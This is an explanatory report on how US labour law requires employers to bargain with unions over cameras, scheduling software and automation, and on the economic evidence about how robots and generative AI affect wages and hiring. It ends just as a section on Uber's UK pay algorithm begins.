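# AI, automation and pay: the evidence, and how unions bargain over workplace technology

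## Algorithmic management and the legal duty to bargain

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pay or shifts, monitoring workers and disciplining them. Automation is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software, whether or not anyone loses a job. Min Kyung Lee and three co-authors coined the term "algorithmic management" in 2015, in a study of how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft assigned, priced and rated drivers' work. Manufacturers were already directing labour by computer in the 1970s, and restaurants and grocery stores now use software to write their schedules.

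A supermarket can have both automation and algorithmic management. Installing self-checkout tills is automation, because machines take over scanning from cashiers. Using software to forecast hourly trade and decide who works on Saturday is algorithmic management for the cashiers, because they do the same job as before but the software does part of their supervisor's. The two can overlap, since if a clerk used to draw up the rota, the software has also automated the clerk's work.

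Under American law, employers have a fairly firm duty to negotiate with a union over how they schedule and monitor workers, and a much less certain duty to negotiate over whether to buy a machine. The law determines whether an employer has to negotiate, but what the union can win is an economic question that depends on each side's fallback, meaning what it gets if they reach no deal.

In the United States, the duty to bargain comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private-sector employees. The Act excludes independent contractors, supervisors, farm workers and government employees, and a separate law governs railways and airlines. The duty arises only where a union represents the workers, and fewer than one in ten private-sector employees belongs to a union. Most American bargaining takes place employer by employer, whereas sectoral bargaining, common in parts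 of Europe, sets terms for a whole industry. American workers also lack co-determination, the legal right of worker representatives to stop an employer from acting alone by withholding consent. In Germany, this right belongs to the works council, which is separate from the union and elected by all employees of a workplace.

### From recognition to arbitration

To show that workers want a union, organisers collect signed cards from a defined group called the bargaining unit. Once 30 per cent of the unit has signed, organisers can ask the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that administers the Act, to hold a secret ballot. If most of those voting choose the union, the Board certifies it as the sole representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. An employer can also recognise a union voluntarily once a majority has signed.

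A third route is in dispute. In *Cemex* (2023) the Board held that an employer whose workers claim majority support must either recognise the union or promptly seek an election. If the employer then breaks the law badly enough to spoil the vote, the Board orders it to bargain anyway. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected that rule in March 2026 in a case about a Kentucky bourbon distillery (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*, 2026), but the Ninth Circuit has enforced it. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) lists *Cemex* among the precedents that the Board's General Counsel, the official who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, wants to challenge.

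Once a union is recognized, it and the employer must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith, but neither has to make a concession. An employer that refuses to meet while it contests the union's election win risks little money. In February 2026 the two Republican members of the National Labor Relations Board declined to make such employers compensate their workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would send stalled first contracts to binding arbitration, but it is not law.

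If talks succeed, the union and the employer, or a group of employers, reach a collective agreement, a binding contract that commonly lasts three years. The union usually promises not to strike during that time, and in return the employer accepts grievance arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether the agreement was broken and, if so, the remedy. A worker or union steward first takes the complaint to a supervisor, and the parties try to settle it at successively higher levels of management. If they fail, the union can demand arbitration. The arbitrator hears witnesses, reads the contract and issues an award, which courts rarely overturn.

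Arbitrators enforce the contract, while the Board enforces the statute. The same change at work can break one, both or neither. For a statutory breach, the union files a charge with a regional office of the Board, whose staff investigate. If they find merit and the case does not settle, the General Counsel's side issues a complaint and an administrative law judge hears it. The losing party can appeal to the Board and then to a federal appeals court. According to the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, a judge's ruling does not bind anyone in other cases until the Board adopts it. The process is slow. In *HPC Industrial Group, LLC* (Amchan, 2026), the charge dates from December 2022, the complaint from April 2025 and the trial from April 2026.

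### Mandatory subjects, impasse and unilateral change

The National Labor Relations Act requires the parties to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These are called mandatory subjects, and the employer must bargain over them if the union asks. Other lawful topics are permissive subjects. Either side may propose them and the contract may include them, but neither side may refuse to sign a contract unless the other accepts its position on one. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), where an employer had refused to sign unless the union accepted, among other things, a clause requiring an employee vote on the company's last offer before any strike.

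Unions that win technology clauses need to know whether each clause covers a mandatory subject of bargaining, because that affects how they can enforce it. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled on three Texas orchestras that had changed their agreement with the musicians' union while it was in force. It held that changing the terms on wages and emergencies was unlawful, but that changing the rules for electing the players' committee was not an unfair labour practice, because those rules were a non-mandatory subject. When an employer changes a clause on a non-mandatory subject, the union can still go to arbitration, since the employer may have broken the contract, but it cannot rely on the NLRB.

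An employer must give the union notice and bargain before it makes a change on a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that making such a change unilaterally violates the duty to bargain much as a flat refusal does. The duty lasts until impasse, when both sides have bargained in good faith and further talks would be futile. The employer may then put its own proposal into effect. An American union can therefore delay a change, obtain information about it and press for better terms, but it cannot veto the change by refusing to agree.

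While a contract is in force, neither the union nor the employer has to discuss changing its terms, and neither can change them without the other's consent. This holds even for changes that workers would like. The NLRB (2026) found that GE Appliances in Louisville acted unlawfully when it raised some employees' contractual pay without the union's consent. Where the contract has no term on a mandatory subject, the ordinary duty applies and the employer must bargain to impasse.

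### Which business decisions count

Almost any business decision affects somebody's job, so the courts have had to decide which decisions fall under "conditions of employment". Two Supreme Court cases set the limits.

Fibreboard Paper Products employed maintenance workers, represented by the Steelworkers, at its plant in Emeryville, California. In 1959, days before their contract expired, the company told the union it would give their work to a contractor, which expected to do it with fewer people and lower benefits. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over that decision. The contractor's staff would do the same work in the same plant under similar conditions, and the company was not making a capital investment or changing its basic operation. It wanted to cut labour costs, which a union can bargain about. The Court also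 upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. He argued that employers need not bargain over decisions "which lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that supplied cleaners to a Brooklyn nursing home. After a dispute with the home over its fee, the company ended the arrangement, dismissed the 35 or so people who worked there and refused their newly certified union's request for talks. The Court divided business decisions by how they affect employment. Choices about advertising, product design and finance affect workers only indirectly, and an employer may make them alone. The order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules are almost entirely matters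 between employer and employee, and the employer must bargain over them. Closing part of a business falls between these groups because it ends jobs but depends on whether the operation makes money.

For that middle group, the Court held that an employer must bargain over a decision with a substantial effect on the availability of work only if the benefit to labour relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. A partial closure for purely economic reasons did not meet this test, because the union had no control over the nursing home's fee and the company might need speed, flexibility or secrecy that bargaining would prevent. The Court added that a union could use such talks mainly to delay the closure.

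The company still owed the union effects bargaining, which covers only the consequences of a change, such as severance or retraining. Decision bargaining is about whether to make the change at all. This distinction is still in use. In a *Case* note of April 2026, Bloomberg Law described a Board ruling that Forepeak Steel was entitled to shut down its business but had broken the law by not bargaining over the effects on its workers.

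Neither judgment settles whether an employer must bargain over a machine that replaces a worker. The *First National Maintenance* majority said in a footnote that it took no view on automation, which would depend on the facts. A union can argue that a robot doing the same task in the same building is like Fibreboard's contractor, particularly if the employer bought it to save on wages and the union could have offered savings of its own. The employer can reply that *Fibreboard* rested partly on the absence of capital investment, and a robot is capital investment. I expect most employers to have the stronger argument when the purchase reshapes the whole operation, but not when one machine takes over one job.

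### Cameras, time clocks and new machines

The duty to bargain is clearer for algorithmic management. Quotas and work rules are on the Court's list of things an employer must bargain over, and its reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program sets the quota. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the Board held that hidden surveillance cameras in the workplace are also a mandatory subject of bargaining. It compared them to drug tests and physical examinations because each can reveal misconduct that could cost a worker the job. Federal appeals courts upheld that approach in 2003 and 2005. In an earlier case on new production technology, *Renton News Record* (1962), the Board found that newspapers should have bargained with the printers' union when a new printing process eliminated composing-room jobs.

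Employers make two arguments against having to bargain over a device. The first is that the duty covers only material and significant changes, and the device doesn't make one. In *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976), the Board cleared a station that had introduced a time clock, because the clock was just a more dependable way of enforcing an existing rule. The second argument is that employers should be free to choose safety equipment and new tools, and that having to bargain first could leave a hazard in place for months.

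Both sides' positions appear in *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), the NLRB's most important recent ruling on workplace technology. Endurance, which hauls rubbish to landfills, decided in August 2020 to put a Lytx camera system in all 400 of its trucks, including the five or six that Teamsters members drove from Florence, Kentucky. One lens faces the road and the other faces the driver. The system records continuously but keeps only the ten seconds before and five seconds after a trigger, such as hard braking, speeding or following too closely. An outside reviewer checks the clip for texting or sleep and scores the event. Endurance then decides whether to coach or discipline the driver.

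The union learned of the plan from a steward in January 2021 and demanded talks. The safety manager replied that "no collective bargaining has been deemed necessary up to this point". A later letter contained a crossed-out but legible line: "bargaining at the expense of safety cannot be a starting point." The judge found that the cameras were a mandatory subject of bargaining and that the company had given the union no timely chance to bargain over them. The Board agreed, holding that Endurance should have bargained before it announced the decision to the drivers and took concrete steps to carry it out, even though a supply shortage had so far kept the cameras out of their trucks. Bargaining was evidently possible, since the two sides had a tentative agreement on how the company could use the cameras eight days before the hearing.

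### Management-rights clauses and waiver

Endurance nevertheless won before the judge because of a phrase in its contract. Most American agreements contain a management-rights clause, which lists what the employer may do on its own authority. Endurance's clause included the right to "implement changes in equipment". The judge reasoned that a truck is equipment and that adding a camera changes it, so the union had already given up its right to bargain over both the decision to install cameras and its effects.

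The judge was applying *MV Transportation* (2019), in which the Board adopted the contract coverage test. Under that test, the Board reads the agreement like any other contract and asks whether a clause that lets the employer act alone covers its action. The clause doesn't have to mention the specific action. In *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, its announcement of the ruling, the NLRB noted that several federal appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit, had rejected the older rule.

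In *Endurance* the Board abandoned the contract coverage standard and returned to the older rule that a union gives up its right to bargain only by a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. The parties must "unequivocally and specifically express their mutual intention to permit unilateral employer action" on the particular matter. A phrase about equipment that did not mention cameras, monitoring or discipline did not meet this standard. The Board traced the rule to 1949 and relied on the Supreme Court's approval of it in *NLRB v. C & C Plywood* (1967), where a clause allowing premium pay for an individual's special skill did not entitle the employer to introduce a premium scheme for a whole group. Under Board precedent, a union that waives bargaining over a decision does not thereby waive bargaining over its effects.

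The argument for contract coverage is that an employer that made concessions to win a broad clause should be able to rely on it, and that no negotiator can list every device that might be invented during a three-year contract. The General Counsel at the time answered that, on the judge's reading, Endurance would hardly ever have to bargain, because almost any change can be described as a change in equipment, processes or job content. That objection is especially strong for AI, because software can alter pay, pace and discipline without any change to the contract. The Board's rule also has a practical weakness, because an employer that loses can seek review in the District of Columbia court, which favours contract coverage.

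### The law in force in late 2026

The *Endurance* rule may not last. The Board went without a quorum for nearly a year and regained one on 7 January 2026. By August it had three Republican members and one Democrat, and by tradition it takes three votes to overturn precedent, as the law firm Troutman (2026) noted. That month Carey announced plans to urge the Board to restore *MV Transportation*, but told regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law. The law firm Taft expects the older test to return, but cautions in *A New NLRB Majority* that the agency's backlog will slow the process. The new majority first reversed precedent on 23 September, in a decision on workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *Endurance* still stood at that point, and employers who act on the expected change before the Board makes it are taking a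 risk.

On 31 October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), issued memorandum GC 23-02 on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She was concerned that tracking workers' movements, recording their conversations, monitoring their computers and using software to discipline them based on the data might deter them from acting together. According to Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025), the memo proposed a rebuttable presumption that such practices break the law. William Cowen, the acting General Counsel, rescinded the memo on 14 February 2025.

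Rescinding the memo changed less than the headlines might suggest, because the memo only set out what Abruzzo would ask the Board to hold and was never a ruling. It also concerned a different right, the freedom to organise and act together, which non-union workers have as well. The duty to bargain over cameras came from Board decisions, which Cowen did not change. The 2026 rulings on orchestras, appliance workers and steel do not concern AI, and Carey's list of priorities does not mention it, so unions and employers arguing over AI have to reason from cases about cameras and clocks.

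### A worked example: shift-scheduling software

Suppose a supermarket's cashiers have a union, and the owner wants an AI program to write the weekly rota. The program would forecast trade, score each cashier's reliability and offer the best shifts to the cashiers with the highest scores.

The statute lists hours as a subject of bargaining, so the owner must bargain over the decision to let the program assign them. The union can also insist on discussing how the scores work, whether a low score can lead to discipline, how much notice workers get of their shifts, and who can overrule the program. It is entitled to relevant information. Endurance also violated this duty when it failed to answer a union's question about cameras at the company's other sites. If the vendor claims that its scoring method is a trade secret, the owner should offer a way to protect it, such as a confidentiality agreement,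 rather than simply refuse.

The owner does not have to bargain over the price or financing of the licence, the use of the same forecasts to order stock, or how the program rates store managers, who are outside the bargaining unit. Even where it must bargain, it does not have to agree. The owner could also argue that the program only applies the supervisor's existing rules more consistently, as in the time-clock case, but the reliability score makes that argument hard to defend.

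How much freedom the owner has beyond this depends on the agreement.

| The agreement contains | Under *Endurance*, the rule in force | If *MV Transportation* returns |
|---|---|---|
| No term on schedules or technology | The owner must give notice and bargain to impasse | The same |
| A general right to "implement changes in equipment" | The owner must give notice and bargain to impasse | The owner can probably act alone, if software counts as equipment |
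| An express right to assign shifts by software | The owner can act alone but must bargain over effects, unless the union waived that too | The owner can act alone; the duty to bargain over effects is unsettled |
| A rule that senior staff choose shifts first | The owner needs the union's consent to depart from the rule | The same |

If the contract has no relevant term, timing matters a good deal, and the owner should approach the union before announcing the program. Once talks reach a genuine impasse, the owner can switch the program on, and if the contract includes a no-strike promise, the cashiers may have no lawful way to stop work over it. Unions therefore try to settle the matter in advance with a notice clause, which requires the employer to tell the union about a new technology a fixed time before using it. An employer that gives notice late has then breached the contract, and an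 arbitrator can order a remedy whichever waiver test the Board applies.

The clerk who used to write the rota is in a weaker position. If the clerk belongs to the bargaining unit, the owner must bargain over severance, retraining or a transfer to the tills. In 1981 the Supreme Court left open whether an owner must also bargain over the decision to abolish a job through automation.

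## How automation changes pay

Automation can affect pay negotiations by changing what other jobs the worker could get and what the employer could do without the worker. Separately, some software sets pay directly, as Uber's does in the United Kingdom.

Economists describe four ways automation affects pay. In displacement, machines take over some of a job's tasks, so the employer needs fewer people for the same output and demand for those workers falls. In the productivity effect, the same machines lower costs, and if the employer passes some of the saving on to customers, it sells more and needs more people for the tasks machines cannot do. Automation also creates new tasks, such as programming and repairing the machines. Finally, in the threat effect, an employer's ability to automate lowers pay even when the employer does not automate.

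Displacement reduces the demand for cashiers when a supermarket installs self-checkout tills. Lower prices might attract more shoppers and so create more work stacking shelves, and someone has to clear errors at the new tills. The remaining cashiers may find it harder to get a raise.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that displacement cut American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. They estimated that from 1987 to 2017 displacement cut it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent.

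Higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI and labour complement each other. With the model's chosen values, a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises productivity about 1 per cent more than pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a long-run case in which wages grow at a rate of (k − a)/σ, where k is the growth rate of capital, a is the speed at which automation takes tasks from workers, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If k falls below a, wages decline and eventually collapse to what a machine doing the same work would earn.

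### The threat effect in numbers

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 40 an hour and could earn 20 in another job. The employer has no substitute for the worker, so it earns nothing without a deal. A deal therefore creates a gain of 20 (40 minus 20). If the two sides split the gain equally, the worker earns a wage of 30 and the employer keeps 10.

Now a supplier offers a machine that could make the same output for 32 an hour. The employer could buy it and keep 8, so its fallback rises from 0 to 8. The gain from a deal shrinks to 12, which is 40 less the two fallbacks of 20 and 8. Each side gets half of that gain on top of its fallback, so the wage falls to 26 and the employer keeps 14 an hour instead of 10. The employer does not buy the machine, because the worker is cheaper.

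Once the machine exists, the wage lies halfway between what the worker could earn in another job and the cost of the machine, so it no longer depends on the value of the output. If customers start paying 50 for the same hour's output, a worker with no machine to compete with gets a raise from 30 to 35, while a worker whose employer could buy the machine stays at 26 and the employer keeps the whole increase.

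| Situation | Output per hour | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 40 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Machine costs 32 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 26 | 14 |
| Machine costs 24 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 22 | 18 |
| Machine costs 32, and automation elsewhere lowers pay in other jobs | 40 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Price rises, no machine | 50 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 15 |
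| Price rises, machine costs 32 | 50 | 20 | 18 | 26 | 24 |

A union can try to raise the wage by negotiating a contract that bars the machine. The employer could then no longer fall back on it, and the wage would return to 30, at least until the contract expired. A duty to bargain alone does less, because an American employer may install the machine after an impasse. A union can also threaten to strike to win more than half of the gain. If it won three-quarters, the wage would be 29 even with the machine available.

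The sums assume that both sides know what the machine costs and that the employer could switch to it at once. But a robot line can take a year or more to install, and the employer loses output in the meantime, so the threat to automate is weaker than it would be if the machine's price were the only obstacle. An employer can also bluff by threatening to install a machine that does not work well.

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built this mechanism into a model of the US economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). In their model, an employer that cannot fill a vacancy may automate the position instead. Workers are scarce in a boom and automation is more profitable, so the threat of it grows when workers could otherwise ask for more pay. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data and concluded that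 this threat explains a good part of why unemployment and vacancies swing so much more than wages over the business cycle, a long-standing puzzle.

That evidence is indirect. Leduc and Liu did not observe any wage negotiations, and other explanations for sluggish pay, such as employers' reluctance to change wages often, could fit the same data. The threat effect is hard to measure because studies that count installed machines miss companies that held wages down by threatening to install machines but never did.

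### Industrial robots and local wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) is the best-known measurement of how installed machines affect pay. It follows 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, across the mainland United States from 1990 to 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated exposure from each zone's mix of industries. A zone with many car workers in 1990 counted as heavily exposed, because carmakers bought the most robots. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in American industry, they predicted each industry's robot purchases from those of the same industry in Europe.

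One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's wages by about 0.77 per cent relative to other zones, and the share of its population in work by about 0.39 percentage points. Other zones gain from the cheaper goods that robots make, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate smaller national losses of 0.42 per cent in wages and 0.2 percentage points in employment. American employers added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the national wage loss from robots was small, but workers in Michigan or Ohio bore much more of it than workers in Florida.

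European studies broadly agree that robots reduce manufacturing employment, but they agree less about total employment. Francesco Chiacchio, Georgios Petropoulos and David Pichler (2018) applied the American method to regions of six European Union countries and found a similar effect, with each additional robot per thousand workers lowering the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that robots had no effect on total employment between 1994 and 2014, because new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing ones. Manufacturers kept their existing workers, often in different roles, and hired fewer young people.

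Studies of individual companies can show more positive effects than studies of regions. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2020) found that French manufacturing plants that automated went on to employ more people, including unskilled workers. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), also using French data, found that companies that adopted robots grew partly by taking business from competitors, which shrank. Counting both groups, they estimated that employment in the industry fell. Aghion's team also studied industries and found employment gains in those facing foreign competition. The French evidence remains in dispute, partly because the two teams measured different kinds of machinery.

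European results on wages depend heavily on which workers are studied. Chiacchio and colleagues found no robust effect on average pay. Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, which links data on Danish workers, firms and robots, estimates that robots raised average real wages by 0.8 per cent but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 per cent. In the German regions most exposed to robots, productivity rose while the share of income going to workers fell. *Automation and Taxation* (2021), which compares whole countries, finds that deeper automation goes with lower wages but more demand for labour.

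Automation can also reduce workers' earnings without changing their hourly rate. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues followed Dutch employees at companies that made a large one-off investment in automation. Over five years the employees lost about a tenth of a year's earnings, mainly because more of them left and spent time out of work. Their wage rates hardly changed. Most of the loss would therefore not have shown up in a study of pay among those still employed.

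Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic (2024) pooled 195 estimates of robots' effect on wages from 19 studies, along with 644 estimates of the effect on employment. They found a bias toward publishing negative results, especially on wages. After they corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero. That average is compatible with Humlum's result, in which most people gained a little but production workers in manufacturing, whom industrial unions have traditionally represented, lost a lot.

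### Wage gaps and jobs that pay above the market rate

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied automation in general, including robots, office software and computer-controlled machine tools. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. For each group they estimated how many of its tasks machines had taken over since 1980, using the group's share of routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income had fallen. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. According to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021), the real earnings of men without a high-school degree were 15 per cent lower than in 1980.

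One weakness of the measure is that labour's share of an industry's income can fall for reasons unrelated to machines, for instance because a few companies come to dominate the industry and raise prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this and for the decline of unions, and concluded that neither played a major role in wage inequality. Tali Kristal and Yinon Cohen (2017) reached a different conclusion about unions. They attributed about half of the rise in American wage inequality to weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage, and about a quarter to computers.

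The two may be harder to separate than either estimate implies, because automation tends to hit the sort of jobs that unions create. The worker in the earlier example earns 30 but could earn 20 elsewhere. Economists call the extra 10 a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could get elsewhere. If the employer cannot lower the wage, because a contract fixes it or because the employer pays well to keep experienced staff, a machine that does the job for 28 is worth buying. The employer saves 2 an hour and the worker loses 10, so together they are 8 worse off. If the wage could change, they could settle at 24, halfway between 20 and 28, and the worker would keep the job.

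Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this has happened on a large scale. Employers have the strongest reason to automate the tasks that carry the highest rents. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the increase in inequality between groups of workers, and that lost rents account for about 10 of those percentage points. They also estimate that the waste from automating jobs just because they paid well cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation.

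Part of the evidence is that wages became more equal within the groups most exposed to automation, as one would expect if those groups lost their best-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the waste depends on whether those jobs paid a rent, meaning more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. If the people in them were more skilled than others of the same age and education, employers were paying for skill, and the waste was smaller than estimated.

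The argument partly supports employers' warnings that high wages encourage automation. Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) found a similar reaction to minimum wages in the United States. When a state raised its minimum, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do, and those already in such jobs became more likely to end up out of work. But the same arithmetic also shows how a union can gain from bargaining over the machine as well as the wage. If a contract stopped the employer from buying the machine at 28, the worker would keep 10 and the employer would lose a saving of 2, so the worker's gain would be more than enough to compensate the employer.

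### Generative AI and jobs

Researchers have measured generative AI's effect on employment much more than its effect on pay. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of their work large language models could do.

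They found no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 per cent. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both the more and the less exposed jobs.

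Employment of young workers fell where people mostly used AI to do tasks outright, and held steady or grew where they used it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, with good reason. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT, although they had returned to their earlier position by late 2022 and then kept falling. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data, which include more large companies.

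Government records show the same pattern as the payroll data. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of state and industry, again mainly because employers hired fewer people. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment fell after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, with larger relative falls in more exposed jobs.

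*Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, matched French employment records with a survey of which companies use AI. According to the figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, by March 2026 permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, a difference of about 75,000 hires a year. Young people already in these jobs were holding on to them, as the number of permanent contracts ending fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Companies that used AI intensively did not differ clearly from others in total employment.

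Swedish and Canadian results are weaker. Employment of Swedes aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by only about 1.6 per cent for women and 0.7 per cent for men, according to ProMarket. Örebro University researchers attributed most of Sweden's overall fall in job advertisements to a weak economy, though they also found young people losing out in exposed fields.

Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whatever a job's exposure to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

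### Generative AI and wages

So far employers have adjusted how many young people they hire much more than what they pay. In the ADP records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Average pay can mislead, because a company that stops hiring juniors is left with older, better-paid staff, so they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to AI exposure, while for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

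Slower raises for people whose jobs AI could do are consistent with the threat effect, but the gap is small and could have other causes. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs most exposed to AI. If a company cut bonuses but not salaries, the records would not show it.

The most detailed study of earnings comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists, software developers and accountants, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that left the choice to staff, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant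 effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but very little of that turned into higher pay.

The Danish result is strong evidence about the first two years but weaker for 2026, because the surveys ended before companies began using AI agents that carry out long tasks alone. Most Danish employees also work under collective agreements, so pay there may be slow to rise or fall.

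At least two things could explain why pay hardly changes while hiring falls. Employers rarely cut wages in the short run and find it easier to leave a vacancy open. Or automation may be pushing pay both up and down, with the two effects cancelling out. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that the outcome depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the simple ones, the job requires more expertise, fewer people can do it, and its pay can rise even as employment falls. If it takes over the expert ones, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

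Workers' fallback options are already weakening in some places. The Bank of Canada reported that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get work. This corresponds to the row of the bargaining example in which the worker's other job pays 16. The productivity effect may also be slow to help. Genre and Parpais reported for the Banque de France on a survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026. The companies expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. Without lower prices, companies are less likely to make the extra sales that would create jobs.

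### Whether unions and works councils change the effect

If bargaining decides who gets the gains from automation, the same robot should harm pay less where workers are well organised. Few datasets cover both automation and unionisation, so there are few tests of this, and most provide more evidence on jobs than on wages.

Germany is the best place to study how worker representation changes the effects of automation, because works councils exist only where employees have elected one, so similar factories may differ in whether they have one. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2024), Findeisen, Dauth and Oliver Schlenker combined workers' employment records with data on which plants had bought robots and which had a council, and followed workers as the robots arrived. More of the existing workers kept their jobs in plants with a council than in plants without one. This advantage shrank when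 labour was scarce and all employers had reason to keep their staff. Older workers, who often struggle most with new technology, did better in both employment and pay where there was a council. Councils did not stop plants from adopting robots, and plants with councils gave more training when the robots arrived.

Protecting current employees may make it harder for others to get hired. Petri Haapanala, Ive Marx and Zachary Parolin (2023), comparing 28 rich democracies from 1998 to 2019, found that where unions were stronger, the spread of robots was associated with a larger fall in industrial employment among young and less educated workers. A likely explanation is that employers who cannot dismiss workers can still stop hiring, and people who have not yet been hired do not vote in union elections. German manufacturers did this when they brought in robots, and American and French employers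 appear to be doing it now with generative AI, though most of these workplaces have no strong union.

Several problems make it hard to draw a firm conclusion. Large, profitable plants with long-serving staff are more likely to have works councils, and those plants might have treated workers better anyway. Employers may also avoid automating a unionised plant because the union would resist, or choose it because its wages are high. In much of Europe, sectoral bargaining sets pay for companies with and without a council, so comparing them understates the effect of unions. Causation can also run the other way, because automation that removes unionised jobs weakens the union.

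A better way to study American unions in general is to compare workplaces where the union narrowly won its election with those where it narrowly lost, as John DiNardo and David Lee did in 2004. They found that a narrow win raised wages very little, perhaps because a new union with bare majority support has little bargaining power. Applying the same method to automation would require many close elections at companies that later bought machines, and it would still miss the older, stronger unions that have won most of the contract terms on technology.

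## Uber's pay algorithm in the United Kingdom

Software can change pay without taking over any of the work, if a company uses it to set the pay for each job. In 2023, Uber replaced the simple formula it used to pay its British drivers with an algorithm whose workings it does not disclose.

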